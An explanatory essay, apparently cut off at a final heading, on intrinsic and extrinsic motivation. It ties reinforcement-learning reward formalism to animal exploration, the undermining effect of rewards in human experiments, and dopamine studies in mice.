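# Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in animals and artificial agents: what exploration and play show about reward

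## Reward, drives and doing something for its own sake

Intrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something for its own sake. Extrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something for what it brings, such as food, money or a score. The first term probably dates from a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Psychologists adopted it because it named behaviour that their theories explained poorly. A rat or a monkey that has eaten and drunk still sniffs round its cage, handles loose objects and wrestles with its companions. The leading theories of the time held that all behaviour served some reward, and that the basic rewards were things like food, water, sex and relief from pain. Computer scientists faced the same problem decades later, when they built programs that learn from reward and wanted some of them to explore.

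### Reward functions and policies

The most exact account of what it means for behaviour to serve reward comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning by trial and error. An agent is whatever does the choosing: an animal, a robot, a program. At each step it is in some state and takes some action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each situation, and the reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens to it. Learning adjusts the policy so that the numbers add up to more over time. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the total the name "return" and notes that researchers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on at successive steps, the return is

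G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose a rat can eat a crumb now, for a reward of 3, or leave it and reach a heap of grain three steps later, for a reward of 5. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the grain is worth 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, and the rat should walk on. If γ is 0.8, the grain is worth only about 2.6, and the rat should eat the crumb. The best policy changes even though the reward function stays the same. The simulations by Barto, Singh and Lewis in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* use a γ of 0.99, which would make the grain worth about 4.85. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent bases its choice on the return it expects on average.

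The steps towards the grain bring no reward themselves, but taking them can still be the best policy. The theory can therefore explain some unrewarded activity, since a well-fed rat that wanders about may be looking for tomorrow's meal. Activity that continues without ever leading to food, or to anything else on the list, is harder for the theory to explain.

### Hull's drive theory and Berlyne's reply

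According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), the psychologist Robert Woodworth took the word "drive" from mechanics, where it means the supply of energy that puts a machine in motion. Woodworth wrote in 1918 that animals have a native tendency to explore. Clark Hull's drive theory, which became one of the most influential in psychology in the 1940s, did not allow for such a tendency.

Hull's theory starts from a deficit in the body, a "tissue need", which produces a primary drive, such as hunger or thirst, that energises behaviour. When a behaviour corrects the deficit, the drive falls, which rewards the animal and makes it more likely to repeat the behaviour. The theory is modelled on homeostasis, the process by which a body holds its temperature or blood sugar near a set level. An animal learns to want everything else by association. Food is a primary reward, meaning that it works from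 the start, and a bell that regularly comes before food becomes a secondary reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies primary reward, and the agent's learned predictions of reward act as secondary reward, because a rise in the prediction reinforces whatever the agent has just done.

There was good evidence that internal states matter in roughly this way. In a 1971 experiment that Barto describes, Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run along an alley for food, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. These rats ran more slowly at once, without first having to learn that the food had become less enjoyable.

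The theory rules out exploring for its own sake. If a rat explores, exploring must reduce some tissue need, or must have accompanied such a reduction in the past. Singh, Lewis and colleagues list the best-known observations against this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*: under certain conditions hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, rats will cross electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

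The grid was a standard instrument, and Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931) describes the version that he and T. N. Jenkins devised at Columbia University in 1924. A rat starts on one side of a metal grid with an incentive on the other. It makes five preliminary crossings, the last with the current on, and the experimenter then counts how often it crosses the live grid in the next twenty minutes. The Columbia group ran this test for hunger, thirst, sex, a mother's litter and exploration, which gave them a common but rough scale for how much a rat wants something. H. W. Nissen, who did the work on litters and exploration, conceded that the only basis for equating a bite of food with a few seconds' contact with a litter was common sense.

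*Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article on this research, describes the rewards the animals worked for. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an area divided into many compartments. They also learned a brightness discrimination when the only reward for a correct choice was sixty seconds in a maze. Monkeys held open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day over many days to watch the activity outside. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure, is based on a 1954 experiment by Butler and Harlow in which a toy train was a stronger incentive for the monkey at the door than a bowl of fruit. That result would be odd if the monkeys valued the view only because they had learned to associate it with food, unless they had just eaten.

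Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thought exploration appears too soon after birth to be explained by a learned association with food (Berlyne, 1970, *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*). A follower of Hull would say that animals learn to like exploring because it often turns up food, just as they learn to like the bell. But an association needs repeated pairings, and a newborn has had very few. Infant rhesus monkeys start to handle objects within the first few days of life, according to *Stimulation Drives*, and by two or three months they learn simple problems for nothing more than the chance to handle something.

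This alone does not rule out that exploration is rewarding only because animals associate it with food, since even a newborn is fed while it looks around. The persistence of exploration largely answers that objection. A secondary reward loses its effect without the primary one, so if a bell rings often enough without food, the animal stops caring about the bell. Singh and colleagues report that the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without any new pairing with food. Anything a monkey learned about looking around from its first feeds should fade over many sessions in which the door opens on a view and never on a meal.

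About twenty studies of whether hungry or thirsty rats explore more gave inconsistent results, partly because many of them confused exploring with simply moving about. *Stimulation Drives* concludes that hunger and thirst probably do increase exploration, but this doesn't mean that hunger is the source of curiosity.

This evidence counts heavily against the view that exploration is a by-product of hunger, but much less against the view that it is a drive of its own. Some theorists added a curiosity drive to Hull's list. Robert White objected in 1959 that such a drive would hardly deserve the name: it answers to no tissue need, it has no climax comparable to eating, and a curious animal seeks novelty, which should increase the drive, whereas Hull's theory requires a decrease. But some of the data resemble hunger. Monkeys kept in the dark for up to eight hours pressed a lever for a flash of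 light more often the longer they had been there, and rats that controlled their cage lights gave themselves a nearly constant amount of light each day. Berlyne also kept part of Hull's theory. He distinguished diversive exploration, in which an animal seeks stimulation from any source, from specific exploration, in which missing information causes discomfort and finding it brings relief. In a preliminary experiment of his, people were more likely to press a key that replaced a blurred picture with a sharp version of it than a key that brought up a different sharp picture.

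### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward in exploring is primary rather than secondary, as does Baldassarre (2019) in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*. In their view, evolution built in the appeal of novelty just as it built in the appeal of food. That makes it less clear what "intrinsic" adds. The word has at least three meanings, and people switch between them.

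"Intrinsic" can mean that the motivation arises inside the agent, but this doesn't distinguish it from extrinsic motivation, because all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it. Food is outside the animal, but circuits in the brain produce the reward signal, and they produce a different one from the same piece of food depending on how hungry the animal is. Curiosity also depends on things outside the animal, since a monkey needs a puzzle or a view to be curious about. Barto and colleagues point out that the signals for hunger and curiosity each mix internal and external information.

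The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent in one box and an environment in another, with a "critic" in the environment that supplies rewards. Barto warns against taking the agent for the whole animal. The agent is only the component that learns from reward, and the "environment" includes the rest of the nervous system, critic included. Hunger and curiosity are therefore on the same side of the boundary, whether it is drawn around the learning component or around the whole animal.

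The second meaning, the usual one in psychology, is doing something for its own sake. Baldassarre finds this definition useful for intuition but unhelpful about mechanism or purpose. He instead defines intrinsic motivations as processes that can drive an agent to acquire knowledge and skills when extrinsic motivations are absent. He also gives a practical way to tell the two apart by their timing. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, while curiosity about a particular object goes away for good once the animal has learned what there is to learn about it, unless it forgets. The monkeys' daily return to the door is consistent with this because the scene outside kept changing, but it shows that the test needs an object that stays the same.

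"Intrinsic" can also mean that nobody assigned the goal. Baldassarre introduces this third meaning by counting the user's goals for a robot as extrinsic. Behavior can be intrinsic in this sense but not in the second, or the other way round. Nobody assigns a wild rat its search for food, but the rat searches for the sake of the food. A program that earns reward whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state will explore with no further payoff, but an engineer decided that it should. Someone who describes an artificial agent as intrinsically motivated could mean either that it acts with no further payoff or that nobody assigned its goal.

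### Proximate and ultimate explanation, and the definition of play

Hull's critics accepted that exploration is useful. A cautious explorer learns where to find food and how to escape danger. They disagreed with Hull about whether an animal explores because exploring has led to rewards earlier in its own life or because the motive to explore evolved.

Biologists distinguish between proximate and ultimate explanations of behaviour. A proximate explanation describes how a behaviour comes about in the individual, through hormones, reward signals and learning. An ultimate explanation describes why evolution favoured the behaviour, or at least tolerated it. Saying that an animal does something "for its own sake" is a proximate explanation. A monkey may look out of a window purely to look, even if monkeys do this because ancestors who looked around left more offspring. Both explanations can be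 true, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

Captive otters often lie on their backs and pass a stone rapidly between their paws. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) looked for both proximate and ultimate explanations in 50 otters of two species. The proximate finding was that otters juggled more when they were hungry. For an ultimate explanation, the researchers tested whether juggling is practice for getting meat out of shells. Frequent jugglers were no faster than other otters at getting mince out of medicine bottles, slit tennis balls and toy bricks. The species that digs its food out of shells also did not juggle more than the one that catches fish, although that comparison is weak because the sample included only six of the fish-eaters. Allison and colleagues suggest that juggling may be misdirected feeding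 behaviour, and may help young otters develop their movements.

Calling it play in the first place takes a definition. People tend to go by whether an animal seems to be having fun, and they see fun more readily in animals that resemble them, a bias that Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, give as the reason for a stricter standard. The biologist Gordon Burghardt supplied one in 2005. Miller (2017), in *Creating a common terminology for play behavior to increase cross-disciplinary research*, quotes his five criteria, which in brief are these:

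1. The behaviour is not fully functional where it occurs: some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or early, or have its parts in a different order or a different target.
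4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigidly fixed form, during at least part of its development.
5. The animal begins it when it has enough food, is healthy, and is under no stress or strong competing demand, such as a predator or a mate.

*Defining and Recognizing Play* specifies that a behaviour must meet all five criteria, each in at least one respect. The otters may not fully meet the fifth, since they juggled most before meals, but a zoo animal waiting for its regular feed presumably still counts as adequately fed. Miller notes that the developmental psychologist Angeline Lillard has questioned the same criterion for human play.

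The second criterion matters more for any argument about reward, because a behavior can meet it by being rewarding. When Miller collected definitions of play from sixteen specialists, the most common feature was that play is rewarding, which eleven mentioned. Two mentioned an evolutionary benefit. A researcher who defines play as rewarding can't then claim to have discovered that animals play because it is rewarding.

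### Three claims about reward

"Animals explore because exploring is rewarding" can mean three things, and they differ a great deal in how much evidence they need.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour can be described as maximising some reward. This is nearly always true but also nearly always uninformative, because for any policy we can write a reward function that gives 1 for whatever action the policy picks and 0 for every other action. The agent then maximises reward perfectly, whether it is a juggling otter or a stone rolling downhill. Such a description is informative only if the reward function is much simpler than the behaviour, or if it correctly predicts what the agent will do somewhere new.

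A stronger claim is that a fixed internal signal shapes the behaviour. "Fixed" means that the rule behind the signal stays the same throughout the agent's life, though its output can depend on the agent's experience. For example, the same novelty-rewarding rule will give less reward for the second visit to a room than for the first. This claim is about proximate mechanism, so it can be tested by changing only the signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The best-known evidence that signals can have this effect is Olds and Milner's 1954 study, in which animals that lacked nothing worked eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain. The study doesn't show that exploration depends on such a signal, much less on one whose rule never changes.

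The strongest claim is that the agent aims at the reward signal, meaning that it represents the signal in some way and picks actions because it expects them to raise it. Barto writes, as is normal in the field, that the agent's objective is to maximise the reward it expects. This is fine as a definition of the learning problem, but the claim that an animal wants to maximise reward needs its own evidence. Reward signals may have taught a rat to look round corners, but the rat may now want to see what is there and have no attitude to the signals themselves.

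The second and third claims predict different behaviour when an agent can get the signal without doing the activity. Suppose an agent knows of a shortcut that would give it the signal without any exploring, and understands how it works but has never tried it. The agent should take the shortcut if it aims at the signal, but if the signal has merely shaped its behaviour, it has no particular reason to, at least until it takes the shortcut once by accident. Ordinary learning will then strengthen that habit like any other. The experiment is hard to run with a rat, because nobody can explain the shortcut to it, and letting the rat try it spoils the test.

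## Monkeys, students and children who solve puzzles unpaid

Unlike the monkeys that got a view for holding a door open, the monkeys in Harry Harlow's puzzle experiments got nothing for their work except an opened puzzle. The best-known experiment, which Harlow published in 1950 with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer, used a hinged metal cover held shut by a pin and a hook. A monkey had to pull out the pin, undo the hook and then lift the cover. Four rhesus monkeys had the assembled puzzle in their cages for twelve days, and the experimenters reassembled it after the monkeys opened it. Four others had the same parts already undone, so they could handle them but had nothing to solve. When the experimenters then tested all eight, the first four were much better at opening the puzzle.

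Learning is the important part of this result. Hull's drive theory could perhaps allow for a monkey fiddling with a hook, but it could not explain how the monkey learned a sequence of steps unless success reduced some bodily need. According to Singh and colleagues, Harlow's monkeys would work at complicated puzzles for hours, and Harlow concluded that they must have a separate manipulation drive.

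Harlow and his colleagues then put food inside the puzzle, and the trained monkeys got worse at opening it. This is weak evidence that rewards reduce interest, although people often cite it as the first sign of that effect. A monkey that knows where the food is may grab at the cover before undoing the pin and the hook, and it could make this mistake without liking the puzzle any less. To find out whether a reward lowers interest, an experimenter has to take the reward away again and see how much the monkey still works on the puzzle.

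### The free-choice test

When people are paid to solve puzzles, an observer can't tell whether they are working for the money or for the puzzles. The free-choice test avoids this problem. The experimenter pays one group to do an interesting task and pays the other group nothing. The experimenter then stops paying, leaves each person alone with the task and some other things to do, and secretly times how long they continue the task.

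The psychologist Edward Deci introduced the method in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In three sessions, his 24 students worked on the Soma puzzle, a set of blocks that fit together into many shapes. Half of them earned a dollar for each shape they completed, but only in the second session. In the middle of every session Deci left the room for eight minutes, and the students could go on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing.

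The paid group spent an average of 248 seconds on the puzzle in the first free period, 314 in the second and 199 in the third, after the pay had stopped. The unpaid group spent 214, 206 and 242. From the first period to the third, the paid group's average fell by about 50 seconds and the unpaid group's rose by about 28. With twelve students in each group, this is weak evidence, and Deci wrote only that motivation "tended to decrease". In another version of the experiment, he told students that they had done much better than average, and their time on the puzzle in the free periods tended to go up.

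Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better-controlled study in 1973. They picked 51 preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers, and asked each child to draw for a few minutes in a separate room. Simply Psychology's *Extrinsic vs. Intrinsic Motivation* describes the three conditions. Eighteen children saw an award beforehand and agreed to draw to win it. Another eighteen got the same award afterwards, as a surprise. The remaining fifteen got no award. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the markers out in the classroom, and observers recorded how the children spent their free play. The children who had drawn for the award spent 8.6% of the time drawing, compared with 18.1% for the surprise group and 16.7% for the group with no award.

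Psychologists call this drop the undermining effect. Children in the surprise group got the same award for the same activity and kept drawing as much as before, so the other children's loss of interest had to do with knowing about the award while they drew.

### Why interest might fall

One explanation is that people work out their own motives much as they work out other people's. A child who draws when nobody has offered her anything can only conclude that she likes drawing, but a child who has agreed to draw for an award has a second explanation and gives less weight to the first. Once the award is gone, she has lost what she thought was her reason to draw. According to Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, Richard deCharms made a similar suggestion in 1968, that larger rewards could make people see their behaviour as controlled by the rewards, which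 could then reduce their intrinsic motivation. Calder also raised several methodological problems with Deci's experiments.

Deci and Richard Ryan developed a different account, self-determination theory. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how Deci's 1971 paper laid its foundations. The theory holds that people need autonomy (the sense that their actions are their own), competence, and relatedness (connection to others). *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* (Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues, 2014) sets out the part of the theory that deals with rewards. A reward can feel controlling, which lowers people's sense of autonomy and their interest in the task. It can also show them that they are good at something, which raises their sense of competence and their interest. Pay for each solved puzzle does some of both, but the theory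 predicts that the controlling effect will be stronger, whereas praise mostly shows people that they are competent.

Both accounts explain why the award had to be expected, and it is hard to separate them by experiment. Lepper and Greene (1975) found that adult surveillance also reduced children's later interest in an activity. This seems to favour self-determination theory, because being watched feels controlling but isn't much of a reason to do a puzzle. Saini, Uppal and Howard (2025) found similar evidence in the workplace. People who perceived financial incentives as more conspicuous also reported more frustration of their need for autonomy, and both were associated with lower intrinsic motivation in tasks that have no set procedure. These are only associations, though, and people who already dislike their work may pay more attention to the money.

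The fall also has more ordinary possible explanations. The paid students may have tired of the puzzle because they had spent more time on it. The children may have enjoyed the drawing less because they were thinking about the award. Or the fall may be a contrast effect, in which an activity seems worse than it used to because people compare it with when they were paid for it.

Simple satiation is unlikely to explain the preschoolers' results, because they all drew for about the same few minutes and had at least a week to recover. A contrast effect also fits poorly, because the children given a surprise award should also have found drawing disappointing without one. Distraction is harder to rule out, because only the children who knew about the award could think about it while they drew.

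Tiredness deserves more weight as an explanation in adults. Goswami and Urminsky (2017) followed people for longer after a temporary incentive ended. Participants worked less at first, then returned to their earlier level or above it. Goswami and Urminsky attributed this pattern to a wish for a break. A study with a single free-choice period straight after the pay stopped would have missed the recovery.

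### The dispute over the size of the effect

By the 1990s there were enough experiments for meta-analyses, which disagreed about whether rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards generally do not. They found a negative effect only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task, and they considered this effect too small to matter much in schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan analysed 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999) and found a clear undermining effect. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed.

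Much of the disagreement was about which results to average. Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks along with interesting ones, and a reward can't undermine interest that people never had. When Cameron and colleagues separated the two in 2001, they found that rewards increased free-choice time on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, they found a negative effect from tangible rewards that were expected and only loosely tied to performance. This is much closer to Deci, Koestner and Ryan's findings than the tone of the exchange suggests.

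The newest of these analyses, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), covers 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table compares its results with the 1999 figures. The measure is *d*, the difference in interest between the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the standard deviation, so a negative number means the rewarded group showed less interest.

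| What the reward was for | Free choice, 1999 | Free choice, 2023 | Self-reported interest, 1999 | Self-reported interest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task at all | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Completing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | no reliable effect |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 | no reliable effect | +0.11 |
| Positive feedback (praise) | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

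If free-choice times followed a bell curve, a *d* of −0.42 would mean that about two thirds of the unrewarded people spent longer on the task than the average rewarded person. The effect is moderate, and the groups overlap a lot. The estimate may be somewhat too large, because Lehtivuori included only peer-reviewed articles, and small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

Unexpected rewards, and rewards that don't depend on doing the task, have no reliable effect in the 2023 analysis (−0.04 and +0.10), which matches the preschool study well. Praise has a positive effect on both measures, though its effect on free choice varies in size with age. Rewards for doing well reduce interest less than rewards for merely completing the task. Self-determination theory predicts this difference, because rewards for doing well give people some evidence that they are competent.

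The columns for self-reported interest are more of a problem for the usual explanation, that payment makes people enjoy a task less. Paid people should then report less interest, but the reported drop is mostly slight. People may be bad at reporting their enjoyment, or free-choice time may fall for reasons that have little to do with enjoyment. A student paid a dollar a puzzle may feel that the job is over when the payments stop, and pick up a magazine without liking the puzzle any less.

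The effect is also less visible outside the laboratory. In Lehtivuori's analysis of workplace studies, performance-based pay had almost no correlation with intrinsic motivation (0.05), though results varied widely between studies. Where employees saw the pay as controlling, the correlation was −0.10. The effect does not appear in every population either. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in which the average effect did not differ from zero.

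### What brain imaging adds

Brain scans might show whether the task itself has become less rewarding or whether people have only stopped choosing it, but the results so far conflict.

The newest study, Ayabe's doctoral thesis *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, scanned 54 people while they played a fun game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. One group earned 200 yen for each success, another heard applause, and a control group got neither. Everyone then played a second round with no rewards. After each round they had three minutes alone to play, read magazines or do nothing.

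The response of the brain's reward areas to the game declined from the first round to the second in the control group, but not in the money and applause groups. Ayabe takes this to mean that rewards preserved people's liking for the game, and argues that it counts against a contrast effect, which should have made the unrewarded game seem worse. But participants' ratings of their own enjoyment stayed steady only in the control group. Brain activity is also an uncertain guide to interest, since Marsden, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, linked weaker responses to stronger intrinsic motivation.

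Ayabe also reports that free play fell reliably only in the money group. It fell by 1.8 games in that group, 1.4 in the applause group and 1.2 in the control group. The money group's drop was 0.6 games larger than the control group's, but the interval for that difference runs from 2.8 games fewer to 1.6 more, so the study doesn't show that paying people reduced their play. It also didn't measure free play before anyone was paid, because the first free period came after the paid round.

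Albrecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 64 people while they looked for small differences between pairs of pictures. While money was on offer, success produced a larger response in the striatum and midbrain, which are parts of the reward system. After the money stopped, the response did not fall below the control group's, and after praise stopped, it was higher. However, the money, praise and control groups did not differ reliably in how many puzzles they solved or how much fun they reported. If pay didn't undermine motivation in this experiment, we shouldn't expect to see undermining in the scans.

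Both studies followed *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation* (2010), in which Kou Murayama and colleagues also used the stopwatch game. After the money stopped, activity in the anterior striatum and prefrontal areas fell, along with people's willingness to play. The researchers concluded that a single valuation system combines the value of the money with the value of the task. The later studies did not reproduce the drop in brain activity, so it is an open question whether the undermining effect has this neural signature.

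### One valuation system or two kinds of motivation?

The undermining effect requires some interaction between interest in the puzzle and desire for money. If the two were independent, taking away the money would leave the interest as it was. A shared system is an obvious place for them to interact, so the effect does not prove that there are two kinds of motivation, one of which drives out the other.

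*The role of rewards in motivation* (Bardach and Murayama, 2025) argues for a single reward system. It points out that the ventral striatum responds both to money and to the satisfaction of learning something, and that the same learning process can strengthen behaviour in both cases. It also argues that a reward can start an interest, since a bored student who studies for a prize may come to enjoy the subject and no longer need the prize. Overlap in a brain region is not conclusive, because one region can contain different circuits, but the behavioural evidence gives no reason to assume two separate systems.

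How one system could produce undermining depends on its reward function. The simplest version adds the rewards up, as engineers often do when they combine a game's score with a curiosity reward:

r = r_task + r_pay

Suppose that solving a puzzle is worth 2 to a student and the dollar is worth 3. The student keeps an estimate V of what a puzzle brings, and after each one moves it some fraction α of the way towards the reward that actually came:

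V ← V + α(r − V)

V stays at 2 for a student who is never paid and climbs towards 5 for one who is. If the pay stops when V is 5 and α is one half, V falls to 3.5, then 2.75, then about 2.4, approaching 2 but never going below it. So a student who used to be paid should do at least as many puzzles as one who never was. On average, experiments with interesting tasks and expected tangible rewards find the opposite. Nothing in the additive model distinguishes an expected award from a surprise one of the same value, either.

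Adding the rewards together does fail here, but a fixed reward function could instead compare each outcome with the recent average. The paid student's average is 5, so an unpaid puzzle worth 2 gives a reward of −3. The student who was never paid has an average of 2, so the same puzzle gives 0. This produces a drop below the control group. But the rule is the contrast effect written as a formula, so the surprise award is a problem for it too. It also wrongly predicts that people will lose interest when praise stops.

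A better candidate explanation is that payment changes how rewarding people expect the task to be, not how rewarding it is. People seldom pay others to do what they would happily do anyway, so an offer of payment is some evidence that a task is a chore. A student who draws that conclusion might lower her estimate of an unpaid puzzle's value from 2 to 1, although solving one would still be worth 2 to her. A surprise award gives her no such evidence beforehand, and praise suggests that she can expect to do well. Her mistaken estimate can last, because if she stops doing puzzles she never finds out that they are still fun. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear once people have done the task unpaid a few more times. The recovery that Goswami and Urminsky observed is consistent with this, but their own explanation, that people wanted a break, also predicts it.

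## What mice and rats do when nothing is asked of them

The monkeys and students who worked without external reward had a puzzle to solve, but the mice in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023) had no task. The researchers put one mouse at a time into an empty, round, black arena, in the dark, for half an hour. A mouse in this situation trots about, turns, rears up on its hind legs, grooms, stops and sets off again. The researchers wanted to know what determines a mouse's next movement when no food, task or signal favours one over another.

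### Dopamine in an empty arena

Software called MoSeq picked out short, recurring patterns of movement in footage from a depth camera. It found 37 common patterns, such as a particular way of rearing or a pause in a particular posture, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. Meanwhile, an optical fibre recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to link movements into sequences.

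Dopamine is of interest here because of its role in learning from reward. Brief bursts of it seem to signal a reward-prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives (r) and the reward it predicted (V):

δ = r − V

This is the bracketed term in the rule that updated the student's estimate of a puzzle, so we can also write that rule as V ← V + αδ. Suppose a mouse finds a piece of chocolate worth 5 where it expected nothing. The error is +5, and the prediction rises. Once the mouse fully expects the chocolate, the error is 0 and learning stops. If the chocolate then fails to appear, the error is −5. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* explains that a reward must be unexpected for an animal to learn about the signal that precedes it.

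A fuller version takes account of changes in what the animal expects later:

δ = r + γV′ − V

V′ is the new prediction after the latest step, and γ is the discount factor. A bell that announces food now produces a positive error by itself, because it raises the prediction before any food arrives. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, cite substantial evidence that dopamine cells in the primate midbrain fire faster than their baseline rate when this error is positive and slower when it is negative. The baseline rate is so low that it can't fall much, so the cells represent positive and negative errors unequally.

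Markowitz and colleagues recorded a burst of dopamine with nearly every movement mice made in an empty arena. If dopamine signalled only errors in predicting rewards like food, there should have been very little dopamine activity. A mouse might arrive expecting some food, but as r stays at 0, its predictions should fall towards 0, and so should the errors.

The spontaneous bursts were also large. In a separate test, the researchers dropped quarters of chocolate chips into the arena at random moments, for mice that had gone three to five hours without food or water. The bursts when a mouse began to eat averaged 2.36 on a standardised scale, compared with 2.12 for the spontaneous ones. This comparison is rough because the chocolate figure comes from only ten bursts.

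The size of a burst was only weakly related to what the mouse was doing at that moment. Two similar ways of rearing could come with different amounts of dopamine, and a classifier given only the dopamine signal could not identify the movement. But the mouse used a movement more over the next several minutes if it had coincided with a large burst, and less if the burst had been small. The order of its movements also became less predictable for a few seconds after a large burst. In the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum, bursts were rarer and did not predict which movements the mouse would use.

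### Adding dopamine with light

These are correlations, and some third factor might cause both the dopamine and the later behaviour. The researchers therefore triggered dopamine release themselves. They gave mice a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine cells and programmed a light to switch on whenever a mouse performed one chosen movement. They set the light to release about as much dopamine as a natural burst. They repeated this with six different movements in each mouse, one after another.

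These mice used the chosen movement more than control mice did, and they continued to do so in later sessions without the light. Other movements did not become more common. When the light came on only for the fastest quarter of a movement's repetitions, the mice learned to perform it faster, and when it came on only for the slowest quarter, they slowed down. Only some of the mice learned, and those whose behaviour most closely followed their own natural dopamine tended to learn most from the light.

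The extra dopamine did not immediately make a mouse start or change a movement. Only much longer stimulation, which produced more dopamine than the mice normally release, made them speed up. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, cites the experiment as strong evidence that dopamine drives learning from moment to moment even without overt rewards. The review also cautions that weak immediate effects in such studies might result from crude measurements of behaviour.

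The light changed only the signal, so this is good evidence that an internal signal shapes what a mouse does when it has no task. It does not show that the mouse wants the signal, although the paper's conclusion that mice build their sequences "as if to maximize dopamine" can be read that way.

That conclusion comes from a computer model. The model uses Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, to fill in a table with a number for each pair of movements. The number Q(a, b) estimates how good it is to follow movement a with movement b. In its usual form, the rule for updating it is

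Q(a, b) ← Q(a, b) + α[d + γ max Q(b, c) − Q(a, b)]

where max Q(b, c) is the value of the best movement available after b. The reward d would normally be food or points, but here it is the dopamine recorded from a real mouse. From this the model learned a pattern of transitions similar to the one that real mice produce, and the match was worse when the researchers shuffled the dopamine recordings in time. The model did best when dopamine both strengthened a transition and briefly made the next choices more random.

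Nothing in such a table refers to dopamine as a goal, so the match is no evidence that mice aim at it.

The model also treats dopamine as the reward itself, although most experiments with rewards suggest that it signals the prediction error. The behaviour is consistent with both, because the new estimate is V + α(r + c − V) whether the light adds an amount c to the reward or to the error. Markowitz and colleagues found that versions of their model with a prediction error also fit the data, and they note that their mice learned too quickly for the experiment to show which account is right.

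### What sets the signal when no reward comes?

Dopamine strengthens some movements more than others, but nobody knows why one turn in the dark comes with a large burst of dopamine and the next with a small one. Markowitz and colleagues suggest four possible sources of this variation, and more than one could be right.

The dopamine burst might come from the brain's movement system. If so, it helps carry out a plan that other regions have already made, and we would still need to explain the plan.

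The bursts in the empty arena could also be action-prediction errors, which measure how unexpected a movement was in its context, whether or not anything good came of it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports such a signal in the tail of the striatum in mice that had learned to respond to sounds. The signal strengthened repeated pairings of a sound and an action regardless of their value. The mice could not learn from it which actions earned rewards, but it helped to stabilise what they had learned. If the bursts are of this kind, calling them reward is misleading, because they would make the mouse form habits without making any movement worthwhile to it.

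The dopamine could also reflect surprise about what the mouse sees, smells or touches. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Dopamine followed the errors in these predictions too, although neither cue had any value to the rats at that stage. This explanation comes closest to curiosity, because the mouse would make a movement more often after it turned up something unexpected. But a featureless arena offers few surprises, so if this explanation is right, the bursts should shrink as the mouse gets to know the arena.

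Both 2025 experiments recorded from other parts of the striatum. This is a serious limitation, because the bursts behaved differently even in the neighboring region.

Finally, the bursts could be random and strengthen whatever movement they coincide with. Markowitz and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the mice's behaviour in the arena changes in a characteristic way over a session, and random reinforcement would not produce a regular pattern.

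Hunger also affects this kind of behaviour. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* used the same software to compare nine hungry mice with eight sated ones. Hunger changed the mix of movements the mice made. Hungry mice also approached a new object in the arena more directly and put less effort into assessing risk. So even if mice don't explore in order to eat, an explanation that ignores hunger will miss part of how they explore.

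The experiment can't show that a fixed reward function explains the mouse's behaviour until someone finds out what controls the dopamine bursts. The rule that produces them might be fixed, or it might change as the mouse learns.

### Running wheels in the wild

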